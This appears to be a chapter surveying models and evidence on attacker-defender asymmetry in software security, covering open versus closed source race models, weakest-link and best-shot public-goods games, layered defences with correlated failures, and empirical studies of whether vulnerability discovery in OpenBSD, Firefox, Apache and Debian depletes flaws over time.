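Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010), in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, reached a conclusion less favourable to open source. They began with a variant of the ten-flaw calculation, which takes the asymmetry claim literally. An urn holds one ball for each piece of a program that someone might check. The program has e flaws, each a ball of a different colour, and the other balls are white. Each of a attackers draws one ball and puts it back, with probability p of drawing any particular flaw. Each of d defenders does the same from a separate urn, with probability q. The attackers succeed if any of them draws a flaw, which has probability

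1 − (1 − ep)^a.

The defenders succeed only if they draw every flaw between them:

e! · Σ C(d, i) · q^(d−i) · (1 − eq)^i · S(d−i, e), summed over i from 0 to d − e.

Here i is the number of defenders who find nothing, C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose them, and S(d−i, e) is the number of ways to sort the others into e groups, one for each flaw, with no group empty. In the slides for their talk, Härtig and colleagues considered a program with 20 flaws, where each person has a 1% chance of finding each flaw. For a 75% chance of success, the attackers need 7 people and the defenders need 424.

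They rejected this model after building it, although they had found that people tend to suggest something like it when asked casually. The model allows both sides to succeed, or neither, and it gives everyone only one look at the code. It also requires defenders to secure the program once and for all by finding every flaw, but to prevent an attack, they only have to find each flaw before the attackers do.

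Their main model is therefore a race for one flaw. Every day, each attacker and each defender draws once, until somebody finds it. If both sides find it on the same day, the attackers win, because they can use a crude exploit at once, whereas the defenders still have to test and distribute a patch. Write P = 1 − (1 − p)^a for the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw on a given day, and Q = 1 − (1 − q)^d for the defenders. The defenders win the race with probability

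Q(1 − P) / (Q(1 − P) + P),

and they win all e races with that probability to the power e. Even if they are certain to find each flaw on the first day, they win a race with probability only 1 − P. Härtig and colleagues took this ceiling as proof that perfect security is out of reach.

They then applied the model to an imaginary program of a million lines with 15 vulnerabilities and 500 attackers. The number of attackers was a guess, since they had found no conclusive studies of it. They assumed that defenders always have the source code and called the benefit of having it α, which is λ under another name. For a defender with a 0.002% chance per day of finding a given flaw, they calculated how many defenders it takes to win all 15 races:

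| α | Defenders for a 60% chance | Defenders for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,466 | 7,654 |
| 5 | 2,977 | 16,706 |
| 2 | 7,815 | 62,088 |
| 1 (open source) | 17,133 | impossible |

They concluded that obscurity deters attackers effectively, and that the extra defenders an open project attracts do not generally make up for losing it.

The word "impossible" depends on the rule about ties. If the steps are hours or minutes instead of days, ties become rare, the ceiling approaches 100%, and the defenders' chance of winning one race approaches D/(A + D), where A and D are the two sides' total efforts. About 71,000 defenders, 142 times the number of attackers, would then have a 90% chance in the open case. That ratio is not far from the hundredfold advantage implied by k·ln(1 + A/D) when k is 10.

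The 90% target is also much stricter than the evidence behind it. Härtig and colleagues chose it because a study had found that an exploit was available before disclosure for 15% of vulnerabilities. That figure describes individual vulnerabilities, but their target is a 90% chance of winning 15 races in a row, which requires a 99.3% chance of winning each one. If the target were 90% per flaw, the open project would need only about 4,700 defenders, even with their tie rule.

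Härtig and colleagues traced their disagreement with Anderson to his method. They wrote that attackers and defenders in his model passively observe software that fails at random, while in theirs both sides actively search for flaws. But a constant daily chance of finding a flaw produces the same exponential survival curve as Anderson's random tests. If closing the code made both sides α times slower, the ratio D/(A + D) would not change, so his theorem would also hold in their model, apart from the effect of ties.

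The disagreement comes from different assumptions about who loses access when a vendor closes the code. Anderson assumed that outsiders without the code do most of the useful testing of a closed system, so secrecy slows the defence as well as the attack. Härtig and colleagues counted everyone outside the company as an attacker or a bystander and ignored defenders who test the binary. In their closed system, therefore, only attackers are slowed, and they find flaws at k/(λt). On their numbers, an open project needs slightly more than α times as many defenders as a closed one for the same 60% chance, but they did not estimate how many defenders a project would gain by opening.

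They did not see their paper as a reason to abandon open source, because it covers only the finding of flaws. They noted that a closed vendor who learns of a flaw and does nothing about it loses much of the benefit of secrecy. They also cited a comparison by Alhazmi and Malaiya of several models of vulnerability discovery, in which Anderson's model fitted the data from real systems worst. Anderson himself had asked for better data. He suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version, to see how the same code fares under both.

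## Weakest link, best shot and total effort, 1983 to 2010

The testing models add up the hours on each side as if all the defenders were one team with one purpose. In practice, many people decide separately how much effort to put into a system's security, and their efforts don't always add up. Economists had met the same problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay. They had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest.

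In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applies these rules to computers and illustrates them with a city's defences. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the rule is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot. Varian notes that many systems mix the three. In these terms, the asymmetry claim is that defence is a weakest-link job and attack is a best-shot one.

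### Who does the work

Suppose two people look after a system. Person i puts in effort xᵢ, which costs them cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. A function F combines the two efforts by taking their sum, minimum or maximum. P(F) is the probability that the system works, and it rises with F by less and less. Each person's expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

A person whose effort counts keeps adding effort until the expected gain from one more unit equals its cost, so that vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ. Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so one unit of effort gives a 63% chance that the system works and two units give 86%. Someone working alone then stops at F = ln(vᵢ/cᵢ), and the system works with probability 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ. Suppose also that Ann gains 4 if the system works and pays 1 per unit of effort, while Bob gains 20 and pays 2. Alone, Ann would put in ln 4, or 1.39 units, and Bob ln 10, or 2.30.

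Under total effort, Bob does all the work. Once the total reaches 2.30, more effort isn't worth its cost to Ann, and if she did contribute, Bob would do that much less. Varian shows that, in general, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the system's reliability and everyone else free rides. The best plan for the two together counts both their gains, 24 in all, and has Ann do all the work, because her effort costs less. She should put in ln 24, or 3.18, which is more than the 2.30 Bob puts in.

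Under weakest link, any effort beyond the other person's is wasted, so each matches the other up to their own limit. Every equal level from zero to 1.39 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by changing only their own effort. Varian expects the highest of these, since both prefer it. Ann, whose ratio is lowest, therefore sets the reliability. The best plan is 2.08 units each. It gives lower reliability than the 3.18 units that are best under total effort, because every improvement takes effort from both people.

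| Rule | What Ann and Bob choose | System works | Best for the two together | System works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Bob 2.30, Ann 0 | 90% | Ann 3.18, Bob 0 | 96% |
| Best shot | Bob 2.30, Ann 0; or Ann 1.39, Bob 0 | 90% or 75% | Ann 3.18, Bob 0 | 96% |
| Weakest link | up to 1.39 each | up to 75% | 2.08 each | 88% |

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, but under best shot the example has a second equilibrium that he doesn't mention. Suppose Ann has put in 1.39. Under total effort, Bob would add 0.92. Under best shot he can't add to her effort, so his best alternative to doing nothing is to put in the full 2.30 himself. That would leave him with 13.4 after costs, compared with 15 if he does nothing, so he does nothing and the system stays at 75%.

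Under total effort, the same comparison leads Bob to do nothing if he chooses first and Ann can see his choice, because he knows that she will then put in 1.39. Varian shows that taking turns under total effort never makes the system more reliable and sometimes makes it less so. He advises letting the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost go first.

Laboratory experiments roughly support the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Their experiments, in which people contributed in turn, strongly confirmed this. Harrison and Hirshleifer also note that people free ride much less often than traditional theory predicts, so the all-or-nothing split between Ann and Bob is probably too stark.

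Varian also worked out how the law could close the gap. Under total effort, a court can fine the person with the lowest cost the amount of the other's loss. If Ann has to pay 20 whenever the system fails, she acts as if her own stake were 24 and puts in 3.18. Under weakest link both have to work, so making one of them liable for every failure isn't enough. The court instead has to set a standard of care, here 2.08 units, and make anyone who falls short of it pay for the other's losses.

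### Adding people

Adding people tends to raise reliability under total effort and lower it under weakest link. If everyone values the system equally but their costs of effort differ, the person with the lowest cost determines reliability under total effort, and the person with the highest cost determines it under weakest link. A larger group is likely to have a lower minimum cost and a higher maximum.

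For example, suppose n people each gain 1 if the system works, and each person's cost per unit of effort is drawn at random between 0 and 1. With the same P as before, the system works on average with probability n/(n+1) under total effort and 1/(n+1) under weakest link. With one person, the probability is 50% in either case. With nine people, it is 90% under total effort and 10% under weakest link, and with 99 people it is 99% and 1%.

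The fall under weakest link comes entirely from differences between people. Varian finds that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, a weakest-link group of any size does as well as possible. Under total effort, a group of identical people puts in the same total whatever its size, but the ideal total rises as the group grows, so the shortfall grows too.

Programming, testing and design follow different rules. Whether the code contains a hole depends largely on the most careless programmer, since one mistake can be enough. Testing is closer to total effort, because different testers find different bugs. Design is closer to best shot, because a project can use its best architect's plan alone. This suggests hiring a few careful programmers, many testers and one excellent architect.

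This advice needs two qualifications. Varian modeled volunteers who each bear their own costs, whereas a company can pay its programmers to take more care than they would choose to. The weakest-link rule also doesn't account for the number of weak links. Ten careless programmers leave more holes than one, which shortens the attacker's search.

### Backups, decoys and selfish experts

Varian's people can only make the shared system safer, but real users can also limit their own losses, for instance by keeping backups. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, add this option, which they call self-insurance. Each of N people faces an expected loss of pL, the probability of an attack times the damage it does. They can buy protection e at a price b and insurance s at a price c, both between 0 and 1, and their expected cost is

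pL(1 − s)(1 − H) + be + cs.

H is the group's protection level: the average (total effort), minimum (weakest link) or maximum (best shot) of everyone's individual protection level, e. Insurance reduces only the buyer's own loss. With an expected loss of 100, full protection costing 10 and full insurance costing 25, everyone would be better off if all bought protection, except under best shot, where one person's protection covers the whole group.

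People often don't protect themselves. Under total effort, one person's protection cuts their own expected loss by only 100/N, so in a group of more than ten it saves less than it costs. Everyone buys insurance at 25 instead. Under weakest link, protection is worth buying only if the least careful person is at least 83% protected. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of not protecting themselves, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them won't, so a sensible person buys insurance here too.

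Grossklags and colleagues conclude that, under best shot, identical people never settle on protection. If they all change their choices together, they all want to protect the system when nobody does, then stop once somebody does. An arrangement where one person protects the system and the rest don't would be stable, but the game doesn't determine who that person should be.

Their main addition is the weakest-target game, in which the attacker breaks into whichever machines have the least protection and leaves the others alone. Someone who wants any computer at all for sending spam might behave this way. Now protection only has to be better than the neighbours'. If everyone is equally protected, each person gains by buying slightly more, and the group keeps edging upwards until protection costs more than it is worth. No fixed set of choices is stable, so in equilibrium people choose at random.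 The probability that a person buys full insurance is

1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1)),

which in the example is 75% in a group of two, 29% in a group of five and about 1.4% in a group of 100. In large groups, people gamble that somebody else will be the easiest target.

The cheapest plan for the whole group is to leave one insured machine unprotected and give all the others a tiny amount of protection. This costs about 25 in total, however many people there are. A central planner would therefore spend less on security than the individuals do and get a better result. Grossklags and colleagues compare the unprotected machine to a honeypot, a computer that defenders set up to attract attackers. The plan fails against an attacker who wants one particular machine.

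Expertise does not solve the problem of free riding. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, compares naive users, who protect the network whenever their own possible loss exceeds the price of protection, with selfish experts, who also consider what other people will do. Suppose the price is 0.5, possible losses are spread at random between 0 and 1, and six people play the best-shot game, each knowing only their own possible loss. The chance that at least one of them protects the network is 98% if all six are naive, 88% if three are experts and 50% if five are experts, because the experts rely on the naive users to protect it. In all three games, adding selfish experts never raises the network's protection, though experts who cooperate improve it dramatically.

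### Attackers who choose how hard to try

In the models so far, attacks come at a fixed rate regardless of defence. Varian ends his paper with a game in which the attacker also chooses an effort. The system works with probability P(x − y), where x is the defender's effort and y the attacker's. The defender pays c per unit of effort and gains v if the system works, while the attacker pays d per unit and gains w if it fails. Varian concludes that the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit decides the outcome. If c/v is below d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker out. If c/v is above d/w, the defender has to use all their resources, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender at that limit.

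On this account attackers have no built-in advantage, since the outcome depends only on costs and stakes. But the derivation has a weak point. Varian finds each side's choice by setting the gain from one more unit of effort equal to its cost. He also assumes that P flattens out as net effort grows, so each further unit of attack does more damage than the last. The point where the attacker's gain equals its cost is therefore the attacker's worst choice.

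With P(F) = 1 − e^(−F) again, suppose the defender's ratio is 0.05 and the attacker's is 0.2. The defender puts in 3.0 units, and the system works 95% of the time. One unit of attack would cost the attacker a fifth of the prize and lower that figure only to 86%, so it isn't worthwhile. Three units would cost three-fifths of the prize but make the attack certain to succeed, so they are worthwhile. Varian's conclusion holds in this example only if the attacker can put in no more than about 2.3 units. The defender can't rely on having the better ratio when the attacker has the resources for one large attack.

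*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson 2017, first circulated in 2010) allows for this by letting both sides choose at random. The two sides commit forces to several targets at once, and whichever side commits more to a target wins it. The defender must hold every target in a weakest-link network but only one in a best-shot network.

If a network has four targets and winning is worth the same to both sides, the attacker of a weakest-link network earns three-quarters of the prize on average, after costs, and the defender earns nothing. The defender leaves the whole network undefended 75% of the time because covering four targets costs too much. The attacker attacks only one target, chosen at random. In the best-shot network the positions are exactly reversed, and the attacker doesn't attack 75% of the time. To break even in the weakest-link network, the defender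 must value success four times as much as the attacker does or have a quarter of the attacker's costs.

This result quantifies the asymmetry, since the defender's disadvantage is the number of targets. It assumes that the larger force always wins. Clark and Konrad had studied a softer rule in 2007, under which each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the forces there, and found that the attacker should then attack every target. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both rules in the laboratory. When the larger force always won, attackers picked a single target more than 80% of the time, as predicted. Under the softer rule they still did so almost 45% of the time, and attacked all the targets less than 30% of the time.

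These contests take place only once, but *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, models a repeated game in which the defender isn't sure which entry point is weakest. The attacker picks the easiest one each round, which shows the defender where to spend money, so waiting to see where attacks occur before spending can be rational.

Suppose a system has five possible entry points, only one of which is easy enough to be worth attacking, and the defender doesn't know which. Securing each costs 10, so securing all five in advance costs 50. Waiting costs one successful attack plus 10, which is cheaper if the attack does less than 40 of damage. The owner then avoids four unnecessary repairs, though an outsider might see the unprotected system as negligence. Waiting makes sense only if the defender notices the attack and can survive it.

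### Chains and layers

The weakest-link games assume that a system is only as secure as its weakest part. In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects that properly designed secure systems are never built that way. Engineers give a plane more engines than it needs to land safely, and a house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks. A company may run a firewall to block unwanted traffic from the internet, monitor its network for anything that gets through, and put antivirus software on each computer. Hoepman also describes an electronic purse system that records every transaction. If a criminal breaks one card and adds money to it, the records reveal the fraud, and shops' card readers can then refuse that card.

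Gaynor disputes the asymmetry claim in *The worst truism in information security*. Gaynor thinks it makes people see every system as either secure or insecure, and by that standard no large system would be secure, because they all have vulnerabilities. Gaynor argues that defenders win if breaking in costs more than the attacker can gain. They can raise the cost by confining each program, so that a single flaw gives access to little, or lower the gain by storing passwords only in scrambled form. Monitoring can even reverse the truism, because an attacker who makes one mistake may get caught.

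Suppose a system has three layers of defense, each of which stops nine attempts in ten, and an attacker must get through all of them. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The attacker needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of getting in, compared with about seven if there were only one layer.

Given enough attempts, the attacker still gets in eventually. Now suppose that each failed attempt also has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

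0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

So an alarm that misses 99 of every 100 failed attempts still keeps out about 10 of every 11 attackers. This works only if the defenders can exclude the attackers they detect, and it is much less effective against an attacker who can return under a new name.

The figure of one in 1,000 also depends on the attacker having to beat all three layers in a single attempt, without learning which layer stopped them. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time, and can tell when each has been beaten, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total, because the difficulties add up instead of multiplying. Attackers who can buy a copy of the system and practise on it can often do this.

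Layers also help in Kovenock and Roberson's model, which covers mixtures of the two kinds of network. If the defender must hold all four parts, but the attacker must defeat three separate defences to take any one part, the defender breaks even with 1.33 times the attacker's stake, compared with four times if each part has only one defence. Real systems are probably closer to this mixture than to a pure chain or a pure set of layers. For example, an attacker coming from the internet may have to get past both a company's firewall and its monitoring, while one who steals an employee's laptop bypasses both.

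Correlation does the most damage to these calculations. Suppose that each layer still lets through 10% of attempts, but that some attempts use a method that defeats every layer at once, such as an administrator's password that switches them all off. The share of attempts that get through is then:

| Attempts that defeat every layer at once | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
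| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If three layers each stop 90% of attempts but one attempt in a hundred defeats every layer, eleven times as many attempts get through as would if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers hardly helps, because that one in a hundred still gets through. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since each one still stops 90% of attempts.

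Designers can easily give several defenses a common cause of failure by accident. Security programs on the same computer all rely on its operating system, so a flaw there may disable them all at once. Such a flaw allowed Schell's team to erase its own traces from the Multics records. The layered safeguards on language models may also share weaknesses.

Gaynor's economic view therefore depends on estimates that are easy to get wrong. Defenders who overrate their monitoring, or who plan for amateurs and are then attacked by a foreign intelligence service, may calculate carefully that their system is safe and still have it compromised. Developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, and Gaynor recommends testing this by having people attack the system.

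## Whether finding flaws uses them up, 2004 to 2022

Paying people to attack a system makes it safer only if they find flaws that a real attacker would otherwise have used. In the testing models this happens through depletion, meaning that a product has fewer flaws left as people find and fix them. Depletion should therefore appear in public records as fewer new reports each year. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this decline and found so little of it that he doubted whether looking for flaws was worth the effort.

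### When it pays to announce a flaw

Rescorla compared two scenarios for the same flaw. In the first, an honest researcher finds it and tells the vendor, who publishes a description and a patch. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and use it to break into the many machines that have not yet been patched, at a cost of C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first, and a small group uses it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch and attackers exploit unpatched machines as in the first scenario, so the total cost is C_priv + C_pub.

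The researcher can also keep quiet, in which case perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw and it will do no harm. Let p be the probability that an attacker finds it independently. Announcing the flaw costs C_pub for certain, while silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average. Announcing therefore reduces the damage only if

p > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub).

If the public phase does ten times as much damage as the secret one, p has to exceed 91%. Rescorla thought the public phase usually did more damage, because few attackers know about the flaw beforehand and owners are slow to install patches.

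To estimate p, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw, he assumed that people find flaws in random order. Then p is at most the share of the product's flaws that anyone finds during its life. If a product has 1,000 flaws and people find 100, p is at most 10%. Nobody knows the total, but the trend in discoveries gives a clue. If the number of flaws is finite and people find a constant fraction of those remaining each year, the discovery rate falls exponentially, and people can estimate the total from the speed of the fall. If the rate stays constant, the number of flaws is effectively endless and p is close to zero.

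### What the ICAT records could show

Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, an index of published vulnerabilities that the US standards institute NIST maintained. He selected programs with at least 20 recorded flaws, which gave him 1,678 flaws, then dropped those he could not date, leaving 1,391. ICAT did not record when a flaw had entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest version it listed as affected.

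He then examined four products separately: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. None had a statistically significant downward trend in the number of flaws found per quarter. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group had a clear decline.

With so few flaws, the lack of a significant trend is weak evidence that the discovery rate was constant. In the best-fitting curves, the rate halves every 1.7 years for Red Hat and every 8.4 years for Solaris, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no decline for either product. Rescorla claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

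Pooling all 1,391 flaws does produce a falling curve, but the curve would fall even without depletion because the records for recent programs are incomplete. The data covered discoveries from about 1997 to 2002. Nobody could have found a five-year-old flaw by 2002 in a program released in 2000, so old flaws are scarce in the pool even if the program is as buggy as ever. Researchers also tended to check only recent versions, which made some old flaws look newer than they were. Rescorla therefore treated the pooled curve as the most depletion that the data could support. He gives its half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, but the exponential curve he fitted has a half-life of 2.8 years.

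Even that much depletion did not persuade Rescorla that announcing flaws is worthwhile. If attackers eventually find every flaw (p = 1), silence only postpones the damage, but the delay still has some value. On his pooled curve, the postponed damage is worth 89% of the same damage today if future costs are discounted at 3% a year, and 66% if they are discounted at 12%. Announcing a flaw is then worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher, or 52% more at the higher rate. Rescorla doubted that it did, because one observer had estimated that attackers exploit a flaw in secret for about a month.

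He recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from break-ins. His argument covers routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and he thought research on new kinds and on automated searching might well be worthwhile. The argument also depends on slow patching, because if most machines updated themselves within days, C_pub would shrink and a much smaller p would justify an announcement.

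His choice between a finite stock and a constant rate leaves out the case that Brady and colleagues had described, in which the supply of ever rarer flaws never runs out but the discovery rate still falls as k/t. The flaws that people find in such a program are mostly the easier ones among those left, so other people are quite likely to find them too. If people have searched the program for t years at a steady pace, a newly found flaw has a failure rate ε with probability density te^(−εt). The chance that others, searching at the same pace, would find it within another s years is

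1 − ∫ te^(−εt) · e^(−εs) dε = s/(t + s).

In Brady and colleagues' model, a flaw first found after five years of searching has an even chance of being found again within the next five, however many flaws remain. An endless supply of flaws therefore doesn't imply that p, the probability of rediscovery, is close to zero. Rescorla suggested fitting the model to better data. How often two people actually find the same flaw is an empirical question, and he had no direct measurements of it.

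### Dating every flaw in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test in *Milk or Wine*, using records they had assembled by hand. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security and kept a public record of every code change. The study covered 7.5 years and fifteen versions, starting with version 2.3, released on 19 May 1998.

They combined OpenBSD's own list of security problems with four public databases and found 140 vulnerabilities. For each one, they found the fix in the change history, then read earlier versions of the code to see when the flaw first appeared. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date. They dated each flaw's discovery to the public report or the first attempted fix, whichever came first.

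Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter call these foundational. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged since version 2.3. The true share could be higher, because their comparison counted a line as new even if only a variable name had changed.

The two percentages invite the conclusion that old and new code are equally buggy, but people had had longer to find the old flaws. Counting only the flaws reported within four years of each release makes the comparison fairer:

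| Code | Million lines | Flaws reported within four years | Flaws per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3 | 10.14 | 59 | 5.8 |
| New in versions 2.4 and 2.5 | 0.70 | 13 | 18.6 |
| New in versions 2.6 to 3.0 | 5.08 | 23 | 4.5 |

The new code as a whole had 6.2 flaws per million lines, about the same as the old. Versions 2.4 and 2.5 had unusually high densities, perhaps because version 2.4 introduced encryption software, which attracts people looking for vulnerabilities. The density in the last row is too low because OpenBSD's developers renamed many files in versions 2.6 and 2.9, and the comparison counted the renamed files as new.

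The evidence for depletion comes from the 87 old flaws. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals, 43.1 to 72.9 and 17.6 to 38.4, do not overlap. The Laplace test, a standard test for trends that Rescorla had also used, showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. The decline was slow, though, since half the old flaws that people found during the study were still undiscovered 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3. The true median time to discovery must be longer, because some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

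Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, which describe how a program's failure rate falls as people remove bugs. Only one, Musa's logarithmic model, gave an acceptable fit. In that model the discovery rate is

k/(t + t₀),

which is the k/t law with a head start, t₀, for the searching people had done before the study began. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 flaws a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. These two numbers imply a head start of about 6.7 years and a k of about 124. On this curve, it would take another 14 years of searching at the same pace to halve the rate again.

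The fit is loose. The curve gives about 55 reports in the first half and 38 in the second, and 38 falls just inside the interval around the observed 28. Ozment and Schechter also use the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. That number is hard to interpret, because in a logarithmic model the total keeps growing as long as people keep searching. In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007), which Ross Anderson supervised, Ozment applied no such model to the OpenBSD data, because the models assume that discoveries are independent and he had found that some led to others. He still found evidence of a falling discovery rate.

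### The missing measurement of effort

The k/t law measures time in hours of searching, but the OpenBSD study uses calendar time. Vulnerability reports do not record how many people looked, for how long or how skilfully. If people spent half as many hours on the 1998 code in the second half of the study, the number of reports would fall by half even without depletion. If they spent more hours, the true depletion was greater than the reports suggest. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this limit, and AI systems have since found old flaws in OpenBSD that people had missed, so a lack of reports does not mean that the code is free of flaws.

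When outside suppliers released several fixes in one package, Ozment and Schechter counted the package as one flaw and dated it by the youngest flaw it fixed. They warn that this may exaggerate depletion. On the other hand, OpenBSD added protections that made existing flaws harder to exploit, and a count of flaws doesn't measure that improvement.

Ozment and Schechter thought their disagreement with Rescorla came partly from ICAT, which often left out older versions that contained a flaw. This can't be the whole explanation, because if ICAT left Windows NT 4.0 out of flaws found late, NT 4.0 would seem to improve faster than it did, and Rescorla still found no significant improvement. Changes in the effort spent looking for flaws are at least as plausible a cause. Rescorla noticed that discoveries in his four products seemed to rise at first, and suggested that more people looked for flaws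 as the products gained users. A small group of developers who audit their code for years may well use up its flaws, while a popular commercial system attracts new searchers as fast as the old ones find the easy flaws.

### Counting the flaws in new code too

Users run whole programs, including new code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, therefore counted repairs to all vulnerabilities, old and new, in three open source projects: the Mozilla family, which includes the Firefox browser, and two programs for running websites, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat. Economic models of security usually assume diminishing returns, which would make the rate of repairs fall as flaws become scarcer and harder to find.

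Neuhaus and Plattner found no convincing fall in the rate of vulnerability repairs. Mozilla's rate dropped from about 1.4 a day in 2007 to less than 0.1, but its developers were moving to a different version control system, and the data came only from the old one. Apache httpd's rate had stayed roughly constant since 2007, and Tomcat's was rising. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that the supply of easily fixable vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out.

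The Tomcat result is weaker than it looks. Neuhaus and Plattner could link only 21 of its 89 recorded flaws to a repair, and none from before 2008, so part of the rise reflects better record-keeping. They also counted each code change as a repair, and nearly every Tomcat flaw needed two because the developers maintained two older versions of the program and had to fix it in both. The steady rate for httpd is better evidence, though it rests on 66 flaws.

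Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox, covering 263 OpenBSD flaws and 1,630 Firefox flaws. They estimated automatically when each flaw was introduced by checking when the lines changed by its patch had last been edited. Those lines often had different dates, so they made one estimate from the newest line and another from the oldest. For one OpenBSD flaw, 63 of the 64 lines that the patch removed dated from version 6.2 and the other from version 4.5, seventeen releases earlier. The two estimates agreed for 38% of the OpenBSD flaws and 44% of the Firefox flaws.

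In both Firefox and OpenBSD, the number of known flaws per line fell almost steadily from release to release. The density in newly added code varied without improving, so Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Firefox had roughly ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD, but people found them sooner, after a median of 308 days compared with 477 for OpenBSD. Firefox also has far more users and pays outsiders for reports, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the code and how much people searched it.

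Part of the falling density comes from the same incomplete records that affected Rescorla's data. Shi and colleagues could count a flaw in a 2019 release only if somebody had found it by 2020, and they warn that the last few releases probably appear to have fewer flaws than they do. The effect can reach much further back. Suppose a program never improves, and each flaw has a constant chance of being found and survives four years on average. Today's records would include 95% of the flaws in a release from twelve years ago, 63% of those in a release from four years ago and 22% of those in last year's. A graph of known flaws would fall by about three-quarters between the oldest and newest of these releases, although the program had not improved.

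Report counts are less affected by this problem. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws, 114 were found after the earlier study ended. The rate was about 20 a year from 1998 to 2005 and 8 a year over the next fourteen and a half years, including flaws in new code. OpenBSD's yearly total fell, unlike Apache's, although nobody knows how much less people were looking for flaws.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from two in the Chromium browser to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaws that developers fix are getting older each year, mainly because the code as a whole is ageing. But vulnerable code still disappears sooner than other code, and in some projects the gap is widening, which Alexopoulos and colleagues take as a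 possible sign of maturity. They are sceptical of falling discovery rates as evidence of maturity, since these may reflect less effort to find flaws.

They also found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which doesn't fit the k/ε spread well. With that spread and steady searching, equal numbers of flaws should last one to ten months and ten to a hundred months. An exponential distribution with an average of four years puts about four times as many in the second group. Lifetimes would follow an exponential distribution if all flaws were about equally hard to find, as in Ross Anderson's story of Paddy and Brian. But Shi and colleagues measured lifetimes more spread out than an exponential distribution allows, with a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasting more than seven years. The true pattern may lie between the exponential and k/ε patterns.

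An earlier study, *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020), examined the programs in Debian, a large collection of free software built around Linux. It found no clear evidence that the vulnerability rate of widely used software falls over time, even in Debian's "stable" releases. New features cannot easily explain this, because stable releases mostly receive only important fixes. The finding conflicts with the OpenBSD result for old code, unless people were searching Debian's programs harder each year.

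### Old code improves while new code arrives

Apart from the Debian result, these findings are compatible with each other if k/t applies to each batch of code from the time of its release. Suppose a company adds the same amount of code every year, people search every batch equally hard, and each batch yields k flaws in its first year, k/2 in its second, k/3 in its third and so on. In year n, people find

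k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

flaws in the whole program. That is 2.3k in year five, 2.9k in year ten and 3.6k in year twenty. Every line of code is becoming more reliable, yet the number of reports rises slowly, much as Neuhaus and Plattner found for Tomcat. If the company stops adding code after year ten, the number falls to 0.67k by year twenty, which resembles what Ozment and Schechter found when they counted only the old flaws.

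In year twenty of this example, the newest batch is a twentieth of the program but contains 28% of the flaws. An attacker who searches only that batch finds flaws more than five times as fast as one who searches the whole program evenly.

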